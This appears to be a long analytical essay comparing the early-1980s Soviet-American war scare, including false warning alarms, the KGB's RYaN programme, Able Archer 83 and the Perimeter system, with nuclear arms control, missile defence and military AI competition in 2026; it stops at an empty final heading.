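# Artificial intelligence and great-power escalation: how far the present resembles the cold war of the 1980s

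## The nuclear war scare of the early 1980s and the terms needed to discuss it

Escalation is a conflict's move to a more dangerous level. Between nuclear-armed states, the highest level is nuclear war, which governments can reach without wanting to. The United States, Russia and China are now building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, intelligence services and cyber operations. Specialists studying how this might affect a crisis often look back to the early 1980s, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were perhaps the worst they had been in twenty years. Some people in Moscow believed the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack, and both sides relied on warning computers that sometimes failed. Historians call this episode the war scare. They usually date it to 1983, though it began around 1980 and lasted through much of 1984, and they still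 disagree about how dangerous it was.

In January 1983 Soviet foreign-policy specialists met to discuss strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. The mood was pessimistic. One participant said that stability was "being disturbed in the 1980's; but is not broken". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review that stayed secret until 2015, records the remark. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a small body that advises the White House on intelligence, wrote the review, and much of the later argument depends on it.

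Stability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is unsure of this ability has a reason to fire early on a doubtful warning, when it could otherwise wait. The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, but the board found that none of its long-range bombers stood ready for immediate take-off and that only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were normally at sea. Moscow had also learned through a spy ring how well the US Navy could track these submarines. It therefore had to rely largely on missiles in fixed silos. In an American simulation of a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could afterwards deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that its war aims required.

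### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Early warning is the system of satellites, radars and staff that detects a missile attack and reports it to leaders. American warnings went to NORAD, the air defence headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens there, at the Pentagon and at the bomber command in Nebraska showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had let data from a training scenario into the computer that handled real warnings. Interceptor aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. A few days later Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain about the danger.

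A faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused the next failure, on 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the other headquarters to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same form as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip began putting twos in place of some of the zeros. Displays in Nebraska and at the Pentagon switched between two missiles, two hundred and none, and bomber crews started their engines. The fault came back three days later. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, writes in his memoirs that one of the alarms of these years reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, by telephone at three in the morning. The first call reported about two hundred missiles and the second about two thousand. Brzezinski was about to ring the president when a third call cancelled the alarm.

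A mistake of this kind matters most to a country that practises launch on warning, a policy of firing one's missiles when an attack is detected, before it lands. The policy appeals to a state that keeps its missiles in silos, because an attack cannot destroy missiles that have already left. The board estimated that 95 per cent of the Soviet silo force could launch within several minutes, and in some exercises missiles flew within three minutes of the order. According to a CIA paper published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified records, the Soviet Union had adopted launch on warning, and its doctrine also had a strong bias towards pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack.

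Accidental escalation is a step up that nobody with authority chose, caused by a fault, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. It would have happened if a leader had fired because of a training tape. A faulty chip caused a very small escalation of this kind on 3 June 1980, when it raised the readiness of bombers without a decision by any political leader.

### RYaN and the search for signs of attack

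Soviet warning was worse: the board estimated that before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles and between 5 and 15 minutes' notice of missiles from submarines. New radars and satellites were improving those figures, but the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, wanted days of warning. It reasoned that preparations for an attack would leave traces. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new administration of Ronald Reagan was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made searching for signs of one their first priority. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It often appears in American documents as VRYAN, where the V stands for the Russian word for "surprise".

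*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces and publishes the surviving files on RYaN from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, including a catalogue of 292 indicators of preparation for nuclear war. Some are what any intelligence service would watch, such as the movement of nuclear weapons or the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Others are domestic, such as full car parks at the White House, guests leaving official dinners abruptly, blood drives, closed museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. Jones thinks the full list looks more rational than the shorter one scholars knew before. That view has some merit, since a government about to fight a nuclear war might well stock up on blood. But a government might also do so after a rise in road accidents, and the catalogue gave officers no good way to tell the difference.

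The board said RYaN also used a computer model, which had been running since 1979 with a database of 40,000 weighted elements and about 200 KGB staff to supply the data. The model expressed Soviet strength as a share of American strength, which was fixed at 100. A score of 60 was considered safe for the Soviet Union, and 70 comfortable. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board thought such a score might influence the leaders because most of them had trained as engineers. But it said it did not know how much the model influenced the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, and had found no link between the model and any military plan.

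The people who collected the evidence knew what their superiors expected to read. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYaN every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. Officers were formally free to report that nothing was happening, but the London station, whose political officers did not believe an attack was coming, sent Moscow what it could find. In March 1984 it cabled a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a matter "of strategic importance". Moscow singled out a report on a local campaign for blood donors for praise. The reports usually lacked sources and context, so a headquarters that already feared an attack read them as confirmation and asked for more, a pattern the board called a self-reinforcing cycle.

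Almost everything known about RYaN in London comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain. The East German files support his account in outline, confirming that the programme existed and had priority, but they also complicate it. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used them to argue that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. It belonged to a KGB institute, not an operational department. In October of that year Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran Soviet foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. The list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's head of foreign intelligence, thought RYaN was a waste of time.

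The board's account of a working computer is hard to reconcile completely with Miles's account of an unfinished project. The name RYaN probably covered several activities at different stages: a model of the balance of power, a collection effort that was certainly under way by early 1983, and a computer system for combining the indicators, which was not ready. If so, RYaN could add to a general anxiety in 1983 but could not issue a warning. The best-documented examples of the cycle, the blood donors and the newspaper story, also date from the spring of 1984, after the most famous events of the scare. A study published by the CIA (1997) judged that genuine fear explained the professed anxiety better than disinformation did.

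### Missiles in Europe and the Korean airliner

The fear was tied to the end of 1983, when the first of nearly 600 new American missiles were due in Western Europe. NATO had decided in 1979 to station them there in answer to the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union was already deploying. Some were slow cruise missiles, and the others were Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could arrive within minutes. Improved radars and satellites had by then raised Soviet warning of an attack on Moscow to about 30 minutes for missiles from the United States and a little over 15 for those from submarines. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II would cut it to about eight. The board estimated that Soviet leaders would in most cases have no more than ten minutes to confer, agree and give orders, and an eight-minute warning would leave them even less.

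Part of this rested on an overestimate. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in Eastern Europe, put it at 2,500. The United States was also building accurate new intercontinental missiles, and in March 1983 Reagan had proposed a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. To Soviet planners, all three together looked like the parts of a first strike. In October the commander of the Warsaw Pact announced preparations to put new nuclear missiles into Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and when the Pershings arrived, Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. This was deliberate escalation, which means choosing to intensify a conflict while knowing that the step will do so. Soviet leaders would have described NATO's deployment the same way.

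On 1 September 1983, a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Airlines flight 007, which had strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov later told the Stasi's chief that the Soviet side had been completely convinced it was tracking a reconnaissance aircraft. The mistake had some basis. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018), an American think tank's short account of the scare, US forces had been probing Soviet air and sea borders in operations so secret that even the American officials who assessed Soviet conduct did not know of them. Those officials saw the shooting as simple brutality, while Soviet officials reportedly decided that the Reagan administration had engineered the incident.

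Specialists call this inadvertent escalation, meaning a deliberate act that the other side sees as more serious than intended. The pilot and his superiors intended the attack, but they believed the target was a spy plane. The remedy differs from the one for accidents. A better chip would have prevented the alarm of June 1980, but no technical repair would have let Washington know what Soviet air defence officers believed they were shooting at.

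### Petrov's alarm and the Perimeter system

On 26 September 1983, three and a half weeks after the airliner was shot down, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites, in service for about a year, falsely signalled that the United States had launched missiles. Miles, following a Soviet commander's memoir, writes of a "mass launch", but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, later said the computer counted one missile and then four more. Petrov reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. Investigators traced the fault to sunlight reflected from high clouds at an unlucky angle to the satellites.

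The story has become a parable about one man who saved the world, but Miles draws a less dramatic lesson. The General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once, and Miles argues that officers who truly expected an American surprise attack would have questioned so quick a dismissal. This argument is somewhat persuasive, though the officers may have been influenced as much by distrust of the satellites as by their view of the Americans. It also rests on a single night when no NATO exercise was under way, and a watch officer who saw five missiles during a week of alerts might reason differently.

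Soviet planners also worried about nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Only the top leaders could release the codes that unlocked the missiles. If an American strike killed them before they released the codes, the board wrote, the arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless". Andropov, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982, was gravely ill with kidney disease by the autumn of 1983.

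Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, was the Soviet answer. Engineers developed it from the 1970s, and it went on duty in early 1985. In the usual account it works in stages:

1. In a crisis the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on, which gives a conditional permission to launch.
2. The system looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, using sensors for seismic shock, light, radiation and air pressure, and tests whether the links to the General Staff still work.
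3. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. If they act, special command rockets take off and fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to whatever missiles, submarines and bombers remain.

Accounts of the third stage differ. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the rocket forces who had worked on the system, insisted that people in the bunker made the last decision. Other Soviet officers and designers contradicted one another in interviews with American researchers in the early 1990s. Some described a launch that needed no human action, while one designer said that the General Staff had considered such a version and rejected it. No public document shows which account is correct. It is also unclear how the system operates now, although the commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that it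 was still on duty.

Perimeter's effect on stability is also debatable. Yarynich defended it as a safeguard because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even after his own death can wait rather than launch on a doubtful warning. This argument applies the logic of second-strike capability to command. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could reassure Moscow but could not deter Washington. As late as 1990, the board found no evidence, in the released parts of its report, that authority to launch had passed to anyone below the political leaders.

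### Able Archer 83

NATO ended each autumn's manoeuvres with an exercise in which headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise, Able Archer 83, was a command-post exercise, in which staffs send messages and make decisions while few troops move. Its main phase ran from 7 to 11 November. In the script, Soviet forces invade Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then cross into West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe, then launches an all-out attack when these fail to halt the advance.

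The exercise was much like earlier versions, and American officials long called it routine, but the National Security Archive (2013) counted at least four new components. NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had kept forces at general alert from the start, while this one began with messages that stepped them, on paper, through each stage up from normal readiness. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. To a Soviet listener, the sequence would have looked more like real preparations for war than in other years, and Soviet doctrine had long assumed that NATO would attack under cover of a large exercise.

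The Soviet response was unusual too. By the board's account, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during previous Able Archers. Air units cancelled all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was chief of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe at the time of the exercise, added details in a 1989 memorandum, which survives in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at 30 minutes' notice, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied throughout. One squadron asked permission to go without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected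 problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that the squadron was loading weapons it had never loaded before.

Perroots learned of the East German alert on 5 November and told his commander, who asked whether American forces should raise their readiness. Perroots advised against it because he thought the evidence too thin. He did not read a second report until December. It described "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" by the Soviet air army in Poland. By his own account, he was no longer certain what he would have advised had he known this in time. An American alert would have been a precaution, but Soviet commanders already on edge might have taken it for the attack they feared, which would have been inadvertent escalation. Perroots averted that risk with a sensible guess, made without the second report.

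### What historians dispute

Those who believe the danger was real rely chiefly on the board, whose members read hundreds of American documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The National Security Archive fought for twelve years to have the report declassified and regards it as the strongest evidence so far. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", but it found the depth of the worry hard to gauge and wrote only that the United States "may have" put relations on a hair trigger. It directed much of its anger at the American estimates of 1984, which had dismissed Soviet fears as propaganda. The board complained that analysts had asked only which explanation was most likely, when they should also have asked what might happen if they rejected the frightening one and it was true.

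Perroots's memorandum is part of the same evidence. It first appeared in 2021, in the State Department's official history of American foreign policy. In 2025, after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original, the department removed all 15 pages on the subject, including the memorandum.

Miles and several other historians reply that American files cannot establish what Soviet leaders thought. An article in War on the Rocks (2021), written in answer to Perroots, also argues that the proof has to come from the Eastern bloc. Miles used the archives of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, the open Soviet papers, and interviews with Soviet officers and officials. He found an East German summary of the script, written in advance, with a note that the nuclear phase served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect how NATO saw the world. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote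 barely more than a page on Able Archer. A General Staff officer recalled that the Soviets listened to NATO's nuclear release network every hour and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the Politburo had never considered the exercise, whereas it had called an emergency meeting the day after the airliner went down.

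This is strong evidence against the boldest versions of the story, such as the claim by Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, in *With Russia and the US, Nuclear Risks Never Go Out of Vogue*, that the United States "almost accidentally provoked" a nuclear war. It is weaker against the board's more modest claim. The KGB's archives remain closed, as do most of the relevant military ones. East German calm is not Soviet calm. Many of the interviews took place a decade or more after the events, with men who had no wish to say that they had panicked. (Gordievsky had motives of his own, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, accused him of inventing the story to please the West.)

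Miles also holds that claims of a near-war go back, directly or indirectly, to the defector Gordievsky. This is true of one piece of evidence, an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, which Gordievsky remembered Moscow sending on 8 or 9 November and which nobody has found. The evidence for the air alerts is independent of him. American signals intelligence picked them up, and Perroots stressed that Gordievsky knew nothing about them.

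The alerts are hard to interpret. Miles treats them as the ordinary response to a large exercise, and partly as a signal to Washington that Soviet forces were ready. He adds that the alert ended on 9 November, just when the exercise turned to nuclear use, although leaders who feared a hidden attack would have had reason to keep it in place. But the board found that the flying ban lasted until the 10th and that the alert was evidently over by the 11th, so his argument depends on a disputed date. It is also hard to see the alerts as a signal when, according to the board, commanders ordered many of the measures to be kept secret, and American intelligence did not notice the halt in flying for about a week. The CIA officials who answered Perroots gave a better reason to doubt that Soviet leaders expected nuclear war within days. They wrote that no Soviet strategic forces except the air units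 in Poland and East Germany had gone to such a high state of alert.

In February 1984, however, an analyst for the Soviet General Staff reviewed NATO's exercises of the previous year in a restricted military journal and complained that it had been difficult to tell them from actual preparation for large-scale aggression. The National Security Archive presents this as evidence that the fear was genuine. It may be, but the analyst may equally have been echoing his minister, Dmitri Ustinov, whom he quotes at the start.

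The evidence supports some of these claims. Soviet leaders feared that the balance was turning against them and that an American first strike might one day become possible, and the KGB gave the highest priority to looking for signs of one. In November 1983, Soviet air units in two countries went to an unusual state of readiness that involved nuclear weapons, which the United States understood only in part and late. There is no good evidence that RYaN raised an alarm over Able Archer, that the whole Soviet arsenal went on alert, or that the Politburo considered striking first that week. It is still not known what the commanders of those air units believed or who above them knew. The State Department's historians reached much the same position in 2021, when they wrote that the motive for the Soviet response "remains unclear".

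### What a later confrontation would need to share

The comparison with the present must therefore rest on the four conditions that made an ordinary exercise worth worrying about, not on the story of a war that nearly began in November 1983.

The first was fear of a first strike. Most Soviet leaders seem to have worried more about the years ahead than the coming week. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, wrote in January 1984 that they were "very nervous" about a decisive shift in military power five to ten years ahead, but not overly nervous about an immediate clash. Andropov told the Stasi's chief in July 1981, two months after his alarming speech to the KGB, that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. Such a fear can last for years without an incident and affect how people interpret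 one when it happens.

The second was short warning time, which depends on what leaders believe a weapon can do as well as on its real capabilities. The Pershing II raised tensions because Soviet leaders believed it could reach Moscow from West Germany, although its range was too short.

The third factor was unreliable machines. In each of the cases above, the machine was wrong and someone had grounds to doubt it. NORAD's officers could telephone the radar stations, and Petrov knew that his satellites were new. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, observed in 1985 that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and he thought Moscow should be just as sceptical of its own computers. The errors did no harm partly because people distrusted the machines, so a more trusted system with the same error rate would be more dangerous.

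The fourth was poor communication, and a shortage of talks was only part of it. Soviet officials expressed a real fear in the language of propaganda, and American analysts dismissed it as propaganda. The US Navy and Air Force ran operations near Soviet borders that American analysts did not know about. The FBI told the board that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had given Soviet intelligence services material that could be read as a plan for a pre-emptive attack. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack.

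## The confrontation of 2026 compared with the 1980s

Fear of a first strike and short warning both depend on the weapons a rival has, and both rivals had far more of them in 1983 than today. The United States held about 23,000 nuclear warheads that year, and the Soviet Union held about 36,000 and was adding well over a thousand a year. The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* gives today's totals as around 4,000 each, so the two arsenals together are about a seventh of their former size. Smaller arsenals do not by themselves make a crisis safer. A few hundred warheads could wreck either country, and leaders with ten minutes to judge a warning get no extra time because the arsenals are smaller.

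| | 1983 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | United States about 23,000; Soviet Union about 36,000; China a little over 200 | United States and Russia around 4,000 each; China about 600 |
| Limits on long-range weapons | SALT II, unratified but broadly observed | None in law since 5 February |
| War | Soviet war in Afghanistan; none in Europe | Russia's war in Ukraine |
| New missiles | SS-20, Pershing II, cruise missiles | Oreshnik, Avangard, Burevestnik, Poseidon |
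| Missile defence | Strategic Defense Initiative; a treaty limits defences | Golden Dome; no treaty |
| Computing | Pentagon programme of about $1 billion over ten years | Private companies spending hundreds of billions a year |

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers). A cap of 800 on all launchers, deployed or not, prevented either side from holding a large reserve ready for a sudden build-up. The two governments also exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, has said the result was "really strong, mutual predictability", in remarks collected by Russia Matters, a Harvard project.

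The treaty had stopped working properly well before it expired. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that any future talks include France and Britain. Both sides then stopped sending data, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals. American officials saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after that, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

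In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes the days around the expiry. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials did not. Trump announced he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only while the United States did. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, had told diplomats in Geneva that the United States had nuclear capacity in reserve and could use it if the president decided to.

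Little has come of this since. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, blamed Washington for the treaty's end in an interview for Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). In August *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, marked six months without limits and described no dialogue between the two governments. In late September Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said that talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). But on 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign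 minister, said that there was no reason to expect negotiations soon, with Washington alone or with China as well, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists writes that strategic weapons are without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Gottemoeller disputes this. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two American analysts (Lewis and Stein, 2026), reports her argument that there was an earlier gap, because SALT I lapsed and the Senate never ratified its successor, SALT II. That gap included 1983, when both governments were keeping informally to SALT II, much as Russia now says it is keeping to New START. Reagan abandoned the arrangement in 1986. The agreements of the 1970s also limited launchers but let the number of warheads grow.

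The legal position in 2026 is therefore less new than it seems. In 1983 the two sides had a set of agreed definitions, a treaty limiting missile defences, and negotiators who met in Geneva for most of the year. They now have none of these. Lewis pointed out that Putin's offer kept New START's numerical limits but dropped the definitions that gave them meaning.

Either side could now enlarge its deployed force, though it would take time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 nuclear weapons onto its bombers, the first of them within days or weeks. It could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but each submarine would have to return to port, and the process would take many months. Increasing the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to a maximum of 800 would take even longer. Russia could add about 400 warheads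 to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines, and hundreds of weapons to its bombers. If both sides added as many as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double.

Gottemoeller thinks Russia would be quicker, because it never stopped putting several warheads on one missile. Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment, also in Russia Matters, does not expect Moscow to rush to increase its numbers. Lewis suspects that American submarines will begin to leave port with more warheads aboard and that the Russians will have no way of knowing. This is a milder problem than the Pershing II was, but it feeds the same slowly growing fear that Soviet leaders had, that the balance was turning against them in ways they could not measure.

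### New missiles and missile defence

The closest modern equivalent of the Pershing II is Russia's Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile with several warheads. Russia fired one at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 and has since placed the missile in Belarus. The 1987 treaty that ended the crisis over the Pershings and the SS-20s banned land-based missiles of this range, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An Oreshnik in Belarus could reach most European capitals within minutes. It can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so a country under attack could not tell which kind was coming. But an Oreshnik in Belarus cannot reach Washington, whereas the Pershings frightened Moscow because they seemed able to kill the leaders who would order retaliation.

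Russia's other new weapons are probably more frightening than destabilising. Avangard is a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at many times the speed of sound. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo. Putin announced successful tests of both in October 2025. When he first presented these systems in 2018, he called them an answer to American missile defences. A cruise missile that flies for many hours is better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack. Such weapons mainly strengthen Russia's second-strike capability, which if anything helps stability.

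The two periods look most alike in missile defence. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was a research programme that cost about $30 billion over ten years and had deployed no shield when the Clinton administration closed it. In January 2025 Trump ordered what became Golden Dome, which also aims to stop missiles of every kind from the ground and from orbit. That May he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish it within about three years. The Congressional Budget Office had just estimated that orbital interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, so a shield against Russia would cost far more than Trump's figure.

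Opponents of Reagan's missile defence programme and of Golden Dome make the same objection. A shield that could never stop thousands of warheads might still stop the few that survived an American first strike, so it looks most useful to a government that means to strike first. Soviet planners reasoned this way about Reagan's programme, and in May 2025 Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement. The objection applies even if the shield would not work, as long as planners in Moscow or Beijing have to assume that it might.

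Golden Dome is potentially more serious than its predecessor for two reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade space-based defences, and Reagan's officials spent years arguing over how much testing it allowed. That restriction ended when the United States withdrew in 2002. Rockets and satellites have also become much cheaper, which makes an orbital layer more practical. China has the most to fear from even a partial shield because it has the fewest warheads to send through one. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that giving up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome is one of the few things Washington could offer Beijing in exchange for limits.

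### War, threats and doctrine

No armies were fighting in Europe in 1983, but Russia has been waging a full-scale war against Ukraine since February 2022. NATO countries supply Ukraine with weapons and intelligence, and Ukrainian drones have hit bombers and early-warning radars in Russia's nuclear forces.

The war in Ukraine came closest to a scare like that of 1983 in the autumn of 2022, when Ukrainian troops had broken through near Kharkiv and were closing in on Kherson. *The new nuclear terror* (Stallard, 2026) describes the episode from American accounts. The CIA reportedly estimated a 50 per cent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for a battlefield, if the Russian rout continued. The director of the CIA flew to Ankara to warn his Russian counterpart, and the American defence secretary rang the Russian defence minister twice.

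Historians may one day dispute this episode much as they dispute Able Archer 83, since what is known of Putin's intentions again comes from American intelligence. But American officials, who were slow to notice the Soviet alerts in 1983, believed in 2022 that they had seen the danger early, and they told Moscow so directly.

Nuclear threats are also more open than they were in the 1980s. In June 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO did not believe the promise, but it did set a public tone. Russia dropped it in 1993. The doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or those of Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with the help of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, a clause that plainly concerns Ukraine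 and its suppliers.

The United States is revising its own nuclear guidance. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours treaties, describes a planned emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in August that the president needed "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional wars in which American survival was not at stake. Jimmy Carter had already called for more flexible and limited nuclear options in a directive he signed in July 1980, which Soviet commentators took as a sign that Washington thought a nuclear war could be fought and won.

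The same review would reportedly give less weight to damage limitation, the destruction of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be launched. Soviet leaders feared such an attack in 1983, so this change would make the present less like that year. Supporters of a larger arsenal object that an American threat to use tactical weapons is credible only if the United States would also come out ahead in a larger exchange. The Arms Control Association replies that their theory is as untested as Colby's. If the new guidance is adopted, a surprise attack on Russia's silos may look less likely to Moscow, but a small nuclear strike in a war over Taiwan or the Baltic states may look more likely.

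China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, as it has since its first test in 1964. But it has built three large fields of missile silos and is putting warning satellites into orbit, and the Pentagon believes it is moving towards launch on warning. If so, China will join the United States and Russia in depending on sensors and computers that can give false alarms, as a faulty American chip did in June 1980.

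### A third nuclear power

The Reagan administration treated China as a quiet partner against Moscow, and China, with a little over 200 warheads, hardly affected the balance. The Pentagon now estimates that China has somewhat over 600, nearly three times the figure for 2020, and projects 1,000 by 2030, according to a fact sheet from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. In 2022 the Pentagon also projected about 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued. That projection covers China's whole stockpile, so it isn't directly comparable with New START's limit of 1,550, which counted only deployed strategic warheads. With 1,500 warheads, China would still have well under half as many as Russia or the United States has today.

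American planners worry about having to deter two large nuclear powers at once. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on President Joe Biden's staff, said that the United States might need more deployed weapons within a few years unless its rivals changed course. But Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said in The Moscow Times (2026) that he expects China to see an American and Russian build-up as a reason to continue its own, and probably to speed it up. Both men may be right, because if Washington sizes its arsenal to match Russia and China together, each of them will see an American force much larger than its own.

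Chinese officials decline to join any talks on limits at this stage. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said in February 2026 that the two largest powers had "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first, and he called Washington the culprit in the arms race. This position makes sense for China, which has the smallest of the three arsenals, but it means Beijing has already refused the American terms of 2026, which would include China in a treaty. Trump has wavered on including China, telling the *New York Times* in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone.

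### The contest in computing

The early 1980s had a race for artificial intelligence too. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to develop machine intelligence for military use. The initiative spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its three showpiece projects were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The planners wrote that defence against nuclear missiles would have to work so fast that commanders would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that nobody could make such software reliable enough, because nobody could test it in a real nuclear war.

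The objection was never tested, because the technology did not arrive. The vehicle could follow a road, but only slowly, and DARPA lowered its aims in the later 1980s. In their history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe useful advances in computing but no machine intelligence. The largest difference between the periods is that the armed forces can now buy systems far beyond anything DARPA planned, whereas in 1983 they wanted machines that could interpret a battle and could not get them.

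Governments buy AI systems mostly from private companies, which also sell to the public. A handful of American technology firms spent more than $300 billion in 2025, largely on data centres and chips. The entire budget of the 1980s Strategic Computing programme, adjusted for inflation, would be a tiny fraction of that sum. China has the only comparable group of companies. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, as Western governments once kept computers from the Soviet bloc, although it has since relaxed some of the rules. Russia has no companies close to this scale, although Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

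In 1983, too, America's rival in computing was a different country from its rival in missiles. Congress funded Strategic Computing largely out of fear of Japan, an American ally without nuclear weapons that had begun its own large computer project the year before. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, because it lacked computers. His remark fits the longer-term fear that Jack Matlock noticed in Soviet leaders. Russia is falling behind again, and China would be in the same position if it came to believe that it was losing.

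### Which past the present resembles

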